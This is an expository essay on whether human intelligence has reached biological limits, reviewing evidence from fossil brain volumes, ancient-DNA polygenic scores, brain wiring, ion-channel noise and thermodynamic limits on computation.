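Brains may have shrunk in our own species too. DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, collected the brain volumes of 985 skulls from the last 10 million years, including those of extinct apes. They fitted connected straight lines to the data, using a computer to find the dates at which the slope changed. The increase in brain size sped up 2.1 million years ago and slowed 1.5 million years ago. About 3,000 years ago brains began to shrink, some 50 times faster than they had earlier grown.

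The team compared human societies with ant colonies and suggested that people in large societies could rely on knowledge that others remembered or wrote down, so a large brain was no longer worth the energy it used. On this account, the brain size that gave the highest fitness had decreased.

Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, argued that the data could not support such a precise date. Only 23 skulls came from the crucial period between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, while more than half of the collection came from the last 100 years. Complex societies also arose at different times in different places, but the analysis pooled skulls from around the world. When Villmoare and Grabowski averaged the *Homo sapiens* skulls from each century and repeated the analysis, the change 3,000 years ago disappeared. They concluded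 that brain size had been stable for 300,000 years.

DeSilva's team replied in *Human brains have shrunk* that this kind of averaging gives a century with one skull as much weight as a century with hundreds. They added skulls from the crucial period and removed a collection that critics had questioned. The recent average was then 1,304 cubic centimetres, or 1,349 using an older worldwide survey, compared with 1,458 before the end of the last ice age. They also listed 19 earlier studies that found a decrease, by 8.5 percent on average.

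The reply makes a fairly convincing case that brains have shrunk since the ice age, but when the decline began is still uncertain. Skulls from before and after 3,000 years ago would differ on average even if the decline had started 10,000 years ago. Bodies have become smaller too, but Hawks calculated that this would account for only about 22 millilitres of the decrease.

It is even less clear that people became less intelligent. Using the rough conversion from brain volume given earlier, a loss of 109 cubic centimetres would correspond to a loss of about 5 IQ points. But that conversion comes from differences between living people, and a brain can shrink because of poor nutrition, a smaller body or tighter packing of the same cells. DNA gives more direct evidence of selection.

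### Ten thousand years of ancient DNA

*Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026), the largest study so far, analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the last 18,000 years. It looked for gene variants that selection had made steadily more or less common. Migration makes this difficult, because a variant can spread across a region without selection when people who carry it move there.

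To deal with this, the team measured how closely each person was related to every other person in the sample. They then asked whether the date when someone lived helped to predict which variants they carried, beyond what their relatedness already predicted. For each variant, the model is:

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *α* + *st* + *g*

Here *p* is how common the variant was in the population a person came from, *t* is the date in units of 58 years (two generations), and *α* is a constant. The term *g* accounts for relatedness and drift, and *s* is the strength of selection. If *s* is 0.01, a variant that starts at 20 percent will reach about 58 percent after 10,000 years. If the model fits the data just as well with *s* at zero, there is no evidence of selection.

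The team found strong evidence of selection at 479 places in the genome, many of them involved in immunity, but they estimate that directional selection caused only about 2 percent of all changes in the frequency of genetic variants.

No single variant has much effect on intelligence, so for traits like this the team used polygenic scores, which add up many variants in a person's DNA, weighting each by its statistical association with a trait in people alive today. The score that predicts results on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations per 10,000 years, with a standard error of 0.12. Most of the rise happened more than 2,000 years ago. In the same units, a score for years of schooling rose by 0.63 and one for household income by 1.12. Selection seems to have acted weakly on a large number of variants, since the team had to remove between 449 and 1,056 places in the genome before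 these three trends stopped being statistically significant.

Polygenic scores can produce false trends if they reflect ancestry instead of biology. A score for height, for example, seemed to have changed dramatically, but the trend vanished when the team allowed for relatedness. The trend for schooling remained after this correction. It also appeared when they took the weights from studies in East Asia, where ancestry patterns are unrelated to those of ancient West Eurasia. When they used weights from comparisons within families, which avoid the problem almost entirely, the trend was in the same direction but the evidence was much weaker, probably because those studies are small.

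### What did selection favour?

A rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the score does not mean that intelligence rose by 0.74 standard deviations, because the score predicts test results only weakly. Casten, Koomar and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans*, found that a similar score correlated at 0.22 with language ability in 350 children. If the correlation with intelligence is about the same, the predicted rise is:

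0.74 × 0.22 ≈ 0.16 standard deviations

That is about 2.4 IQ points in 10,000 years. The change is small, but it is more than ten times the 0.2 points we would expect from the average rate of brain growth. The true genetic change could have been larger, because a score includes only some of the variants that matter. It could also have been zero if the variants had different effects in the past.

Akbari and colleagues warn that researchers built the scores from people in industrial societies, whereas for most of the period nobody took intelligence tests, earned a household income or went to school. Many of the same variants lower the risk of traits linked to type 2 diabetes. Selection might have favoured them because they changed how the body stores fat, with any effect on thinking as a by-product. The team compared variants that affect schooling through cognitive ability with variants that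 affect it in other ways, such as personality, and found no significant difference in how strongly selection had favoured them.

The score for brain volume showed no trend. If brains shrank during this period, the cause may have been diet or living conditions rather than genes, though the score could be too crude to detect a genetic change. There is also no sign that any rise in intelligence involved selection for larger brains.

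Another ancient DNA study suggests caution about how widespread directional selection was. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, used a different method on 7,244 people from five parts of the world and found only 31 clear cases of selection on single variants. They attribute the difference from the results of Akbari's team mainly to their own stricter threshold, and their method would miss much of the weak selection that Akbari's team looked for. For traits that depend on many variants, their strongest result was stabilising selection on women's waist-to-hip ratio.

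Both kinds of selection may have acted on the mind at once. Casten and colleagues divided their score into two parts and tracked each in 3,244 ancient West Eurasians. The part covering most of the genome rose over time, as in Akbari's study. The other part came from small stretches of DNA that changed unusually fast after the human and chimpanzee lineages split. It predicted language ability but not nonverbal intelligence, and it stayed flat for almost 20,000 years.

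The team found that these variants were also associated with complications at birth, perhaps because they enlarge the baby's head. If the variants do improve language, this could explain why they didn't spread, and it would be a clear example of a harmful side effect keeping a mental ability from increasing. But the statistical method finds the combination of measurements that correlates best with the score, so it can exaggerate the connection. The link with language also needs testing in more children, although the team found supporting evidence in several larger groups.

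### Selection in the last century

In recent generations, selection on some of these scores has reversed. Augustine Kong and his colleagues reported in 2017 that the average score for years of schooling had fallen by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade among about 130,000 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. People with higher scores had fewer children, and had them later. At that rate, it would take about 630 years to undo the increase of 0.63 standard deviations that Akbari and colleagues found over 10,000 years. This comparison is rough because the two teams built their scores from different studies.

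In 2022, David Hugh-Jones and Abdel Abdellaoui found a similar pattern in Britain. Among about 410,000 people in UK Biobank, a large medical database, scores that predicted more education and higher earnings also predicted fewer children. They argued that the reason was largely economic, because people who can earn more lose more income when they take time off work to raise a child.

This selection has probably had little effect so far on how well people think. Average intelligence test scores rose considerably in many countries during the twentieth century, presumably because of better schooling, nutrition and health. The reversal is more interesting as evidence about why intelligence might stop rising. Work, education and contraception changed in 1910, while physical limits stayed the same. The same variants can therefore help people leave more descendants in one society and fewer in another,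 as we would expect if the level of intelligence that is best for reproduction changes with circumstances.

### Was there still variation to use?

If the scores do track intelligence, selection was still raising it in West Eurasia after farming began, by making the variants that increase it more common. This counts against the idea that human brains had already reached a limit, since at a hard limit those variants would have had no effect. It counts especially against a limit set by brain size, because the score for brain volume didn't change.

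The evidence doesn't show how far away a limit might be, because a species slightly below a limit could also gain two or three IQ points. Some of the gain might have come from removing harmful variants, which would bring brains closer to the best their present design allows without improving the design. How much further selection could raise intelligence using the variants people already carry depends on how many there are and whether their effects keep adding up.

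The rising scores also fit the timing explanation and a moving optimum equally well. Under a moving optimum, intelligence could have been level for 200,000 years and started rising again because farming, trade and crowded villages made it more useful, or because food became easier to get. DNA from people who lived 20,000 to 50,000 years ago could separate these possibilities. If the scores were already rising then, intelligence had probably never stopped increasing. If they were flat, lack of time would be a poor explanation.

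## Limits from wiring and signal speed

We can't learn from ancient DNA how much higher human intelligence could have gone. The obvious way to raise it is a bigger brain with more neurons, but communication between neurons gets harder as a brain grows. Several researchers have tried to calculate the size at which further growth would stop helping.

### Why each added neuron adds less

Neurons send signals to one another along nerve fibres. In a larger brain, the fibres between distant regions are longer, so signals take longer to arrive. Thicker fibres carry signals faster, but they take up more room and push neurons further apart, which makes the fibres even longer.

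In a bare fibre, signal speed rises with the square root of the diameter. Doubling the diameter therefore makes signals only about 40 percent faster and doubles the energy the fibre uses, according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*. Many long fibres are insulated with a fatty layer called myelin, and their signal speed rises in direct proportion to the diameter. But a fibre twice as wide still takes up four times as much space.

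*Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter* (Wen and Chklovskii, 2005) calculates how fibre thickness affects signal delay in a small patch of tissue where every neuron can connect to every other through bare fibres. If the fibres take up almost no space, making them four times thinner halves the signal speed but hardly brings the neurons closer, so the delay doubles. If the fibres fill the whole patch, making them four times thicker doubles the speed but makes every distance four times as long, so the delay also doubles. The delay is shortest at a thickness between these extremes. Even at that thickness, only about 10,000 neurons could all connect to each other with delays of around a millisecond. With the 10 billion or so neurons of the human cortex, the delay would be several seconds.

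Real brains avoid this by having many short connections and few long ones. In Wen and Chklovskii's simplest model of a whole brain, each neuron sends one insulated fibre to a distant region. Suppose there are *N* neurons, and each long fibre has diameter *D* and length *L*, which is roughly the width of the brain. If these fibres fill the brain, its volume is:

*L*³ ≈ *N* × *L* × *D*², so *L* ≈ √*N* × *D*

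A signal in an insulated fibre travels at about 5 metres per second for each micrometre of diameter. With *D* in micrometres, the delay in microseconds is:

delay ≈ (√*N* × *D*) ÷ (5 × *D*) = √*N* ÷ 5

Fibre diameter doesn't affect the delay, because thicker fibres make the brain wider by the same factor as they make signals faster. The delay is about 20 milliseconds for 10 billion neurons, and about 0.6 milliseconds for the 10 million in a mouse's cortex. Both figures are rough. Four times as many neurons would need eight times the volume, and signals would take twice as long to cross it.

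The same reasoning may explain why brains have separate grey and white matter. Grey matter contains the neurons' cell bodies and their local connections, while white matter consists mostly of insulated long-distance fibres. Running all the long fibres through the grey matter would push neighbouring neurons apart and slow communication between them.

White matter takes up a larger share of larger brains. Zhang and Sejnowski, in *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter* (2000), attributed this to the longer fibres a larger cortex needs. But the extra white matter doesn't keep large brains as well connected as small ones. Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues, in *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity in the Human and Nonhuman Primate Brain* (2021), compared scans of 14 primate species, the smallest a galago with a cerebrum of 2.6 cubic centimetres. For the species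 with suitable scans, they divided each half of the cortex into 50 regions and looked for fibres between them. They found 52 percent of the possible connections in the galago, compared with 31 to 37 percent in great apes, including humans. Connections shorter than a fifth of the brain's length made up 36 percent of the total in the galago and 60 percent in humans.

This kind of scan misses some fibres and shows others that don't exist, and several of the species were represented by a single animal. Still, microscope studies of fibres suggest a similar problem for large brains. According to *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*, most fibres are about equally thin in large and small brains, and large brains only add a few thick ones. *Difference in axon diameter and myelin thickness* notes that the thick fibres don't fully make up for the longer distance between the two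 halves of the brain.

Humans have some of the sparsest brain connections of any primate in the comparison, so sparser connections have not prevented intelligence from rising, but they may still be a disadvantage. In a 2014 study described in Scientific American, people with more direct routes between brain regions tended to have higher IQs. A larger brain with equally direct routes would presumably be more intelligent still, but the routes would take up a lot of space.

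### Memory per second

Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick (1995), in *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain*, tried to find the best size for a brain like ours. They treated it as a control system that compares the present situation with memories of past ones. By their definition, a system is more intelligent if it can compare more memories in a given time and take in more information from its senses. They deliberately left out how well it reasons about what it finds, so two brains with the same memory and speed would count as equally intelligent even if one drew much better conclusions.

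They first considered how many connections each part of the brain should have. If there are *M* synapses (the contact points between neurons, which they treat as units of memory) and each connects to *I* others, the number of steps a signal needs to reach any of them is:

steps = log *M* ÷ log *I*

Each step takes about 2 milliseconds. More connections mean fewer steps, but they also make the brain larger, so signals spend longer travelling. The article gives these times for a brain with 10^15 synapses:

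| Connections per synapse | Steps | Time at synapses (ms) | Time crossing the brain (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| All the others | 1 | 2 | 10,000 |

The last brain would be 100 metres wide. Cochrane and his co-authors think the human brain has about 10,000 connections per neuron, and argue that this is ideal because a signal's steps take as long in total as its trip across the brain. But the sum of two times isn't necessarily smallest when they are equal. With 1,000 connections, a signal would need five steps, which would take 10 milliseconds. The brain would be a little under half as wide, so crossing it would take about 5 milliseconds. The total would be about 15 milliseconds instead of 20, so even in their own model, the human brain is not quite at the optimum.

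They then asked what would happen if a brain grew to four times its volume by making its fibres thicker. Signals would travel twice as fast, but the brain would be 4^(1/3) = 1.59 times as wide. The rate at which it could process information would change by a factor of:

2 ÷ 1.59 ≈ 1.26

Cochrane and colleagues describe this as only a 25 percent gain in intelligence. Their arithmetic is right for insulated fibres. In bare fibres, doubling the speed requires four times the diameter, and so sixteen times the volume. The brain would then be 2.5 times as wide, and signals would take longer to cross it.

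The small gain depends on how the brain uses its extra volume, however. All of it goes into thicker fibres and none into more memory, although memory is half of their definition of intelligence. Suppose the brain kept its fibres the same thickness and added neurons instead. In Wen and Chklovskii's simple model, four times the volume would hold 2.52 times as many neurons, and the delay would be 1.59 times as long. If memory increases in proportion to neurons, the memory it could reach per second would change by a factor of:

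2.52 ÷ 1.59 ≈ 1.59

That is a gain of 59 percent. The comparison shows that a brain could gain more than 25 percent from a fourfold increase in size, though neither number is a prediction about real brains.

### Blood supply and heat

A larger brain also needs more blood vessels. Cochrane's team imagined joining eight small brains into one twice as wide, and adding an artery and a vein to supply the middle. They found that doubling a brain's width doubles the share of its volume taken up by blood vessels. Vessels now take up about 7 percent of the human brain. If the brain's width doubled three times, vessels would fill about half of it, and the tissue that does the thinking would have about 250 times its present volume.

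Later, the article has blood vessels becoming a problem at a much smaller brain size. It says a brain with eight times the present volume would process information 12 percent less efficiently than the brain does now. It doesn't show the calculation, but the figure fits a brain in which vessels take up 56 percent of the space. Vessels would take up that much if their share doubled with every doubling of *volume*, from 7 to 14 to 28 to 56 percent. But a brain with eight times the volume is only twice as wide, so by the article's own derivation the share should be 14 percent.

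We can redo the calculation with that figure. Fibres with eight times the volume carry signals √8 = 2.83 times as fast, and the brain is twice as wide, so the gain before allowing for blood vessels is 1.41. The share of the brain left for other tissue falls from 93 to 86 percent:

1.41 × 0.86 ÷ 0.93 ≈ 1.3

In this calculation, the 12 percent loss therefore becomes a gain of about 30 percent, which is still small relative to the increase in brain size.

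The article also puts the brain's heat output at about 50 watts, roughly three times the real figure of 16. This error makes the brain seem harder to cool than it is, but it doesn't affect the speed estimates, which don't depend on heat output.

Cooling doesn't seem to be much of a limit. Karbowski (2009), in *Thermodynamic constraints on neural dimensions, firing rates, brain temperature and size*, modelled how blood carries heat out of the brain. By his figures, about 12.6 cubic centimetres of blood flow each second through a human brain of 1,400 cubic centimetres. Warming that much blood by 1°C takes about 48 joules, so 16 watts of heat would warm it by about 0.3°C and 50 watts by about 1°C. Mammals can survive brain temperatures several degrees above normal.

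If a brain doubled in size, it would produce twice as much heat but also receive twice as much blood, so its temperature would stay about the same. Each cubic centimetre of a larger brain gets slightly less blood, but it also uses less energy. Karbowski concluded that heat does not significantly limit brain size.

Pumping the blood shouldn't be a serious problem either. Each time a brain doubles in volume, its blood has to pass through another pair of large vessels, but wide vessels offer little resistance. Cochrane's team calculated that the total pressure needed to overcome this resistance would never exceed 7.2 kilopascals, however large the brain became, and a human heart already produces about 13 kilopascals.

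### Hofman's model

In *Evolution of the human brain*, the neuroscientist Michel Hofman (2014) reached a similar conclusion about human intelligence with a different argument, which starts from measurements of the brains of monkeys, apes and humans. Across these species, the cortex's grey matter grows as brain volume to the power 0.985, so it takes up nearly the same share of every brain. White matter grows as brain volume to the power 1.241, so its share rises as brains get larger. This leaves a smaller share for everything else, including the cerebellum and the brainstem.

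The following equation is a reconstruction of his model. It uses his two exponents, with constants chosen to come close to his results. *V* is brain volume in cubic centimetres:

remainder = *V* − 0.071*V*^1.241 − 0.42*V*^0.985

For a human brain of 1,400 cubic centimetres, the second term gives 570 of white matter and the third gives 527 of grey matter, which leaves 303 for everything else. Other sizes work out as follows:

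| Brain volume (cm³) | White matter | Grey matter | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22 | 39 | 39 |
| 1,400 | 570 | 527 | 303 |
| 2,000 | 887 | 750 | 364 |
| 3,600 | 1,839 | 1,337 | 424 |
| 5,000 | 2,765 | 1,848 | 387 |
| 7,000 | 4,198 | 2,574 | 228 |
| 8,790 | 5,569 | 3,222 | about 0 |

The remainder peaks at a brain volume near 3,600 cubic centimetres and disappears near 8,790, close to Hofman's own figures of 3,575 and 8,750. The reconstruction behaves in the same way as his model but is not exact, since its remainder reaches 424 cubic centimetres at the peak and his reaches 366.

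Hofman argues that the brain reaches its maximum processing capacity at the peak. He thinks a brain beyond it would have more cortical neurons but might be worse at integrating their activity. A brain of 8,750 cubic centimetres built on this plan could not work, because it would have no brainstem to keep the animal breathing.

But the equation contains only volumes, not intelligence or signal speed. The peak is where the tissue outside the cortex stops growing, and we need a separate argument to show that thinking stops improving there. A brain of 5,000 cubic centimetres would have 38 percent more grey matter than one at the peak, and would still have more tissue outside the cortex than a human brain does. That tissue wouldn't shrink back to its human volume until the brain reached about 6,200 cubic centimetres.

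The amount of tissue outside the cortex is also a poor measure of intelligence. Elephants have far more neurons outside the cortex than humans do, but this is not generally thought to make them more intelligent.

### Extending the curve beyond the data

The peak is also at a brain size more than two and a half times that of humans, the largest in Hofman's data, so he had to extend the curve far beyond his measurements to reach it. Small errors in the white matter exponent, which he gives as 1.241 ± 0.020, therefore shift the peak greatly. If we keep the curve fixed at a brain of 100 cubic centimetres and vary the exponent within that range, the peak falls anywhere between about 2,500 and 5,500 cubic centimetres.

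Other measurements move it much further. In the 14 primate species that Ardesch and colleagues studied, white matter grew as grey matter to the power 1.10, with a plausible range of 0.99 to 1.21. Hofman's two exponents imply a power of about 1.26. We can put the newer values into the reconstruction while keeping the human volumes the same:

| White matter grows as grey matter to the power | Brain volume at the peak |
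|---|---|
| 1.26 (Hofman) | about 3,600 cm³ |
| 1.21 | about 5,800 cm³ |
| 1.10 | more than 100 times the human volume |
| 0.99 | no peak |

A brain of the size in the third row would weigh more than most people, so that row is not a realistic forecast. The two studies also measured brains in different ways. But if a modest change in one exponent can move the supposed limit from a few litres to more than a hundred, we can't use the curve to find the limit.

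The curve doesn't fit humans very well. It predicts that white matter makes up 41 percent of a human brain, but Hofman reports that the actual share is about 35 percent. If humans already need less white matter than the curve predicts, a larger-brained descendant might too.

Other mammals follow different curves. In *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species*, Mota, Dos Santos and colleagues (2019) compared several groups of mammals and found that they share no single relationship between white and grey matter, and that white matter volume is not optimised to minimise wiring. Ardesch's team reports that white matter doesn't outpace grey matter in hoofed mammals such as deer and giraffes. Elephants and sperm whales already have brains larger than Hofman's peak, so brains of that size can work, even if these animals don't use them to think better than humans do.

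### A best size two or three times ours

If the calculations are right, the best brain would have about twice the present human volume according to Cochrane's team, and about two and a half times according to Hofman. Hofman also describes an older estimate based on the folds of the cortex. Fibres from the neurons in each fold have to pass through a narrow opening at its base, and the total area of these openings would be greatest in a brain of about 2,800 cubic centimetres, twice the size of ours.

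None of these estimates places humans at the limit, although Hofman writes that we have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence. If wiring had stopped human brains from growing, we would expect them to be close to the best size for wiring, but they are only about half that size.

The gain from growing to that size might be small. In Cochrane's model, the human brain performs about 20 to 30 percent below the best possible, and performance changes little over a wide range of sizes. Cochrane and his colleagues conclude that genetic engineering could never make a tenfold difference, because it would have to improve the fibres, the synapses, the length of each nerve pulse and heat removal all at once. But a species could be more intelligent than humans without being ten times better at anything. We also don't know how 25 percent more memory per second would affect reasoning, because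 no one has measured how the two are related.

Both models also assume that the basic plan of the brain stays the same, so at most they describe a limit on that design. Hofman acknowledges this and accepts that new structures or more specialised regions could evolve. The evolution of mammals gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. Rodent species with larger brains also have larger neurons, so a rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms, according to Scientific American. Humans fit the same number into 1.4 kilograms because most primate neurons stay small even in species with larger brains. Whether neurons could be packed even more tightly depends partly on how thin a working nerve fibre can be.

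Wiring may still help explain why human brains stopped growing. In Wen and Chklovskii's model, the memory a brain can reach per second rises only with the square root of the number of neurons, so four times as many neurons would double it. The food a brain needs probably rises roughly in proportion to its number of neurons. Natural selection could therefore stop adding neurons once more would lower fitness, even if they would still make the brain more intelligent.

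## Limits from noise, energy and the properties of proteins

A brain with a better layout would still have to be built from the same materials. Thinner nerve fibres would leave room for more neurons, and signals that used less energy would let the same amount of food support a larger brain. The proteins that carry the signals largely determine how thin the fibres can be and how little energy the signals can use.

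### Why nerve fibres are noisy

The inside of a resting nerve fibre is about 70 millivolts more negative than the outside. The fibre's membrane contains ion channels, which are proteins with a pore that can open and close. When the voltage inside rises a little, sodium channels tend to open. Sodium ions (charged atoms) flow in and raise the voltage further. The current spreads ahead and opens the next channels, producing a pulse that travels along the fibre without fading. Potassium channels then open and restore the resting voltage, and pumps later move the ions back.

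Each channel is a single molecule, and the molecules around it constantly jostle it. As Castelvecchi, in *Faster, Smaller, Better*, explains, channels open and close at random many times a second, and an electrical signal only changes how likely they are to open. In a thick fibre the random openings average out. White, Rubinstein and Kay, in *Channel noise in neurons*, give the size of the fluctuations in the current relative to its average:

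relative noise = √((1 − *p*) ÷ (*N* × *p*))

Here *N* is the number of channels and *p* is the chance that a given channel is open. If *p* is one half, the noise is 1 percent with 10,000 channels, 10 percent with 100 and 50 percent with four.

A thin fibre has fewer channels, and each one that opens changes the voltage more. If the fibre is thin enough, a single channel that stays open slightly too long can start a false pulse.

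### The thinnest fibre that works

In 2005, Aldo Faisal, John White and Simon Laughlin used a computer model to find how thin a nerve fibre can be before it produces false pulses. These pulses became exponentially more common as the fibre got thinner, according to the news item *Axon size matters*. They began to appear at a diameter of about 0.15 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) in a fibre from a mammal's cortex and 0.2 in one from a squid, according to BioNumbers' *Diameters of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear*. Below about 0.1 micrometres, there were so many that the fibre was useless for communication.

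Faisal and Laughlin (2007), in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, compare this limit with real fibres:

| Fibre | Diameter (micrometres) |
|---|---|
| Too noisy to use, in the model | below 0.08–0.1 |
| Fibres that carry pain signals | 0.1–0.2 |
| Parallel fibres of the cerebellum | 0.2 on average |
| Local branches of neurons in the cortex | 0.3 on average |
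| Reliable, in the model | above 0.5 |

The thinnest real fibres are therefore at the limit, and many others are only two or three times as thick. Being so thin also makes their signals noisier. Faisal and Laughlin sent the same input down a simulated fibre 60 times, varying only the random behaviour of the channels. In a fibre 0.2 micrometres thick with squid channels, a false pulse appeared about once a second. Real pulses almost never failed, but their timing varied, with a standard deviation of 0.38 milliseconds at the start and about 0.6 after 2 millimetres. Some pulses arrived several milliseconds early or late, depending on which pulses had gone before. Over those 2 millimetres, the information in each pulse fell from about 3.5 bits to 2.6.

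These problems remained when the researchers changed the number of channels, the current through each one or the temperature by up to half. This suggests that no small adjustment to the proteins would help much. It doesn't rule out a very different channel that rarely opens by accident, although no one has shown that such a protein could also respond quickly.

A brain might do better to keep most of its fibres at their present thickness, even if its ion channels produced no noise. The cortex contains up to 4 kilometres of local fibre in every cubic millimetre of grey matter. At a diameter of 0.3 micrometres, that much fibre fills about 28 percent of the space. At 0.1 micrometres it would fill only 3 percent, so the same neurons would fit into about three quarters of the volume, and distances would shrink by 9 percent. But signal speed in a bare fibre rises with the square root of its diameter,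 so signals would travel at 58 percent of their present speed and take almost 1.6 times as long to arrive, even over the shorter distances.

Cell bodies have a similar limit, which Faisal and Laughlin put at a diameter of about 3 micrometres. *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* reports that simulated compartments less than 2 micrometres across fired spontaneously about 30 times a second. Cell bodies that small would also not hold enough mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy.

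### How precisely a channel can measure voltage

The channel's surroundings are noisy too. A channel detects voltage from the charged ions near it, and the number of ions there keeps changing as they drift about. Betancourt and Machta (2026), in *Thermal fluctuations set fundamental limits on ion channel function*, calculated how much this limits any sensor of a channel's size in salty water. The error shrinks as the channel takes longer over its measurement:

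error = *V*₀ ÷ √(*t* ÷ *τ*)

*V*₀ is between 180 and 900 millivolts, depending on the sensor's width, and *τ*, the time local charge takes to rearrange itself, is about a billionth of a second. If *t* is 10 microseconds (millionths of a second), then *t* ÷ *τ* is 10,000 and its square root is 100, so the error is between 1.8 and 9 millivolts. Real channels respond to changes of about 10 millivolts in about 100 microseconds, and the fastest fibres need a response in about 10 microseconds. Evolution has therefore brought channels to within about a factor of ten of what Betancourt and Machta think is possible, though they can't exclude a better way of sensing charge.

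This is the best candidate so far for a hard limit, because it depends on heat and the charge of an ion more than on the details of any protein. But it applies to a single channel, and a cell can average over many. By the same calculation, a cell that used its whole surface as a sensor could measure a slow signal to within about 0.25 millivolts in 10 microseconds. Cells already have roughly the channel density needed to approach that precision.

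### The least energy needed to erase a bit

Physics also sets a minimum energy for some kinds of computation. Suppose a memory holds either a 0 or a 1, and a machine resets it to 0 without keeping any record of what it held. Two possible states have become one. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow that uncertainty simply to disappear, so the machine has to release heat into its surroundings. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the smallest possible amount, now known as the Landauer limit:

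energy per erased bit = *kT* ln 2

*T* is the temperature in kelvin and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the result is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per erasure. Estimates of the brain's power range from 10 to 20 watts, and 20 watts would be enough for about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about artificial intelligence and the brain, says in his essay *Brain Efficiency* that the brain has about 2 × 10^14 synapses, each active about once every two seconds. At 10^14 synaptic events a second, the brain uses enough energy per event for about 70 million erasures, so it seems to be very far from the limit. Computers also exceed the limit by many orders of magnitude, according to *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025).

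But the answer depends on how much computation we think happens at a synapse. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts the minimum power for the brain's computation at 2.37 watts, and concludes that the brain uses only 1.26 times that on computing and communication. This assumes 6.24 × 10^18 calculations a second, each erasing 128 bits. That is more than 60,000 calculations for every synaptic event, all as precise as a computer's high-precision arithmetic. Real synapses are probably much less precise, so the result is poor evidence that the brain is near the limit.

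It is also unclear whether the Landauer limit applies to synapses. *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (2025) points out that the limit concerns irreversible operations on stored bits and does not directly restrict continuous, analogue computation. In the idealised networks it analyses, a calculation done slowly enough needs no energy, while storing what the network has learned takes a few *kT* per connection.

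### Cannell's case that the brain is near its limits

Yudkowsky claimed that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than it needs to, because every signal moves thousands of ions across a membrane. Cannell argues that this compares the brain with a machine that could not work, and that a realistic minimum has to include the energy needed for reliability, analogue precision and wiring.

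To store a bit reliably, a device needs an energy barrier between the 0 and the 1, or heat will flip it. The chance that heat carries the bit over a barrier of energy *E* is roughly *e*^(−*E*/*kT*). This is about 2 percent for a barrier of 4*kT*, which is far too high for long calculations, and about 4 in a billion billion for a barrier of 40*kT*. If the device loses all 40*kT* whenever it erases a bit, it uses more than 50 times the Landauer limit.

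Cannell thinks that a synapse does something like multiplication, and that the more precise ones can tell apart about 256 levels of strength, or 8 bits. A synapse represents a level by the number of ions that cross it. Random variation in a count of *N* ions is about √*N*, so it takes about 256² = 65,536 ions to distinguish 256 levels. Cannell's own estimate is 100,000, each using about 0.1 electronvolts (1.6 × 10^-20 joules). For 10^14 events a second, the power is:

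100,000 × 1.6 × 10^-20 × 10^14 = 0.16 watts

The three ways of counting give very different results:

| Assumption | Minimum power (watts) |
|---|---|
| One erased bit per synaptic event | 0.0000003 |
| 100,000 ions per synaptic event (Cannell) | 0.16 |
| 6.24 × 10^18 high-precision calculations a second | 2.37 |

Cannell then adds the wiring. He treats a fibre as a chain of steps, each about a nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) long, and each step uses about 10^-19 joules to copy one bit. His figures imply about a million kilometres of fibre carrying 10 bits a second, which would need about 1 watt. He puts the brain's actual power at about 10 watts and concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size.

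The number of ions needed depends heavily on the assumed precision. Cannell cites measurements that put the average synapse at about 5 bits, or 32 levels. By the same rule, 5 bits would take only about 1,000 ions, a sixty-fourth as many as 8 bits. He replies that the most precise synapses use most of the energy, so average energy use stays high even if most synapses are imprecise. That is reasonable if enough synapses reach 8 bits, but he chose 8 bits partly because artificial neural networks need about 5 to 8 bits to learn well.

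### What his critics say

The main reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by the LessWrong user DaemonicSigil, argues that physics requires none of these assumptions. A high energy barrier protects a bit while it is in use, but a device could recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, and would have to lose only *kT* ln 2. Multiplication doesn't have to be analogue either. A digital device could in principle multiply two 8-bit numbers using less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 by Cannell's method. Moving information has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

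Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional computers, which throw away the energy of each signal, and that brains are computers of this kind. Machines that recover the energy may never be practical at room temperature. He accepted that he should always have written "limits for conventional computation". But he didn't accept that a reliable erasure could use as little energy as *kT* ln 2. He thinks an erasure at that energy would take almost unlimited time or leave the bit wrong half the time. He also objected that the figure for digital multiplication leaves out the wires inside the multiplier.

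The energy needed to erase a bit reliably does depend on the method. Wimsatt, Boyd and colleagues (2020), in *Refining Landauer's Stack*, found that it is far above the Landauer limit if the sequence of control steps is the same forwards and backwards. This supports Cannell's view that simple ways of erasing a bit use a lot of energy, but it doesn't show that every way must.

Cannell's model of wiring has held up less well. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, the physicist Steven Byrnes points out that the voltage in a short metal wire rises along its whole length almost at once, so no energy is needed to copy the signal repeatedly along the wire. Computer chips lose so much energy in their wires because their switches need about 500 millivolts, although less than 1 millivolt would be enough to send the signal. Energy use rises with the square of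 the voltage, so in principle the loss could be about a million times smaller.

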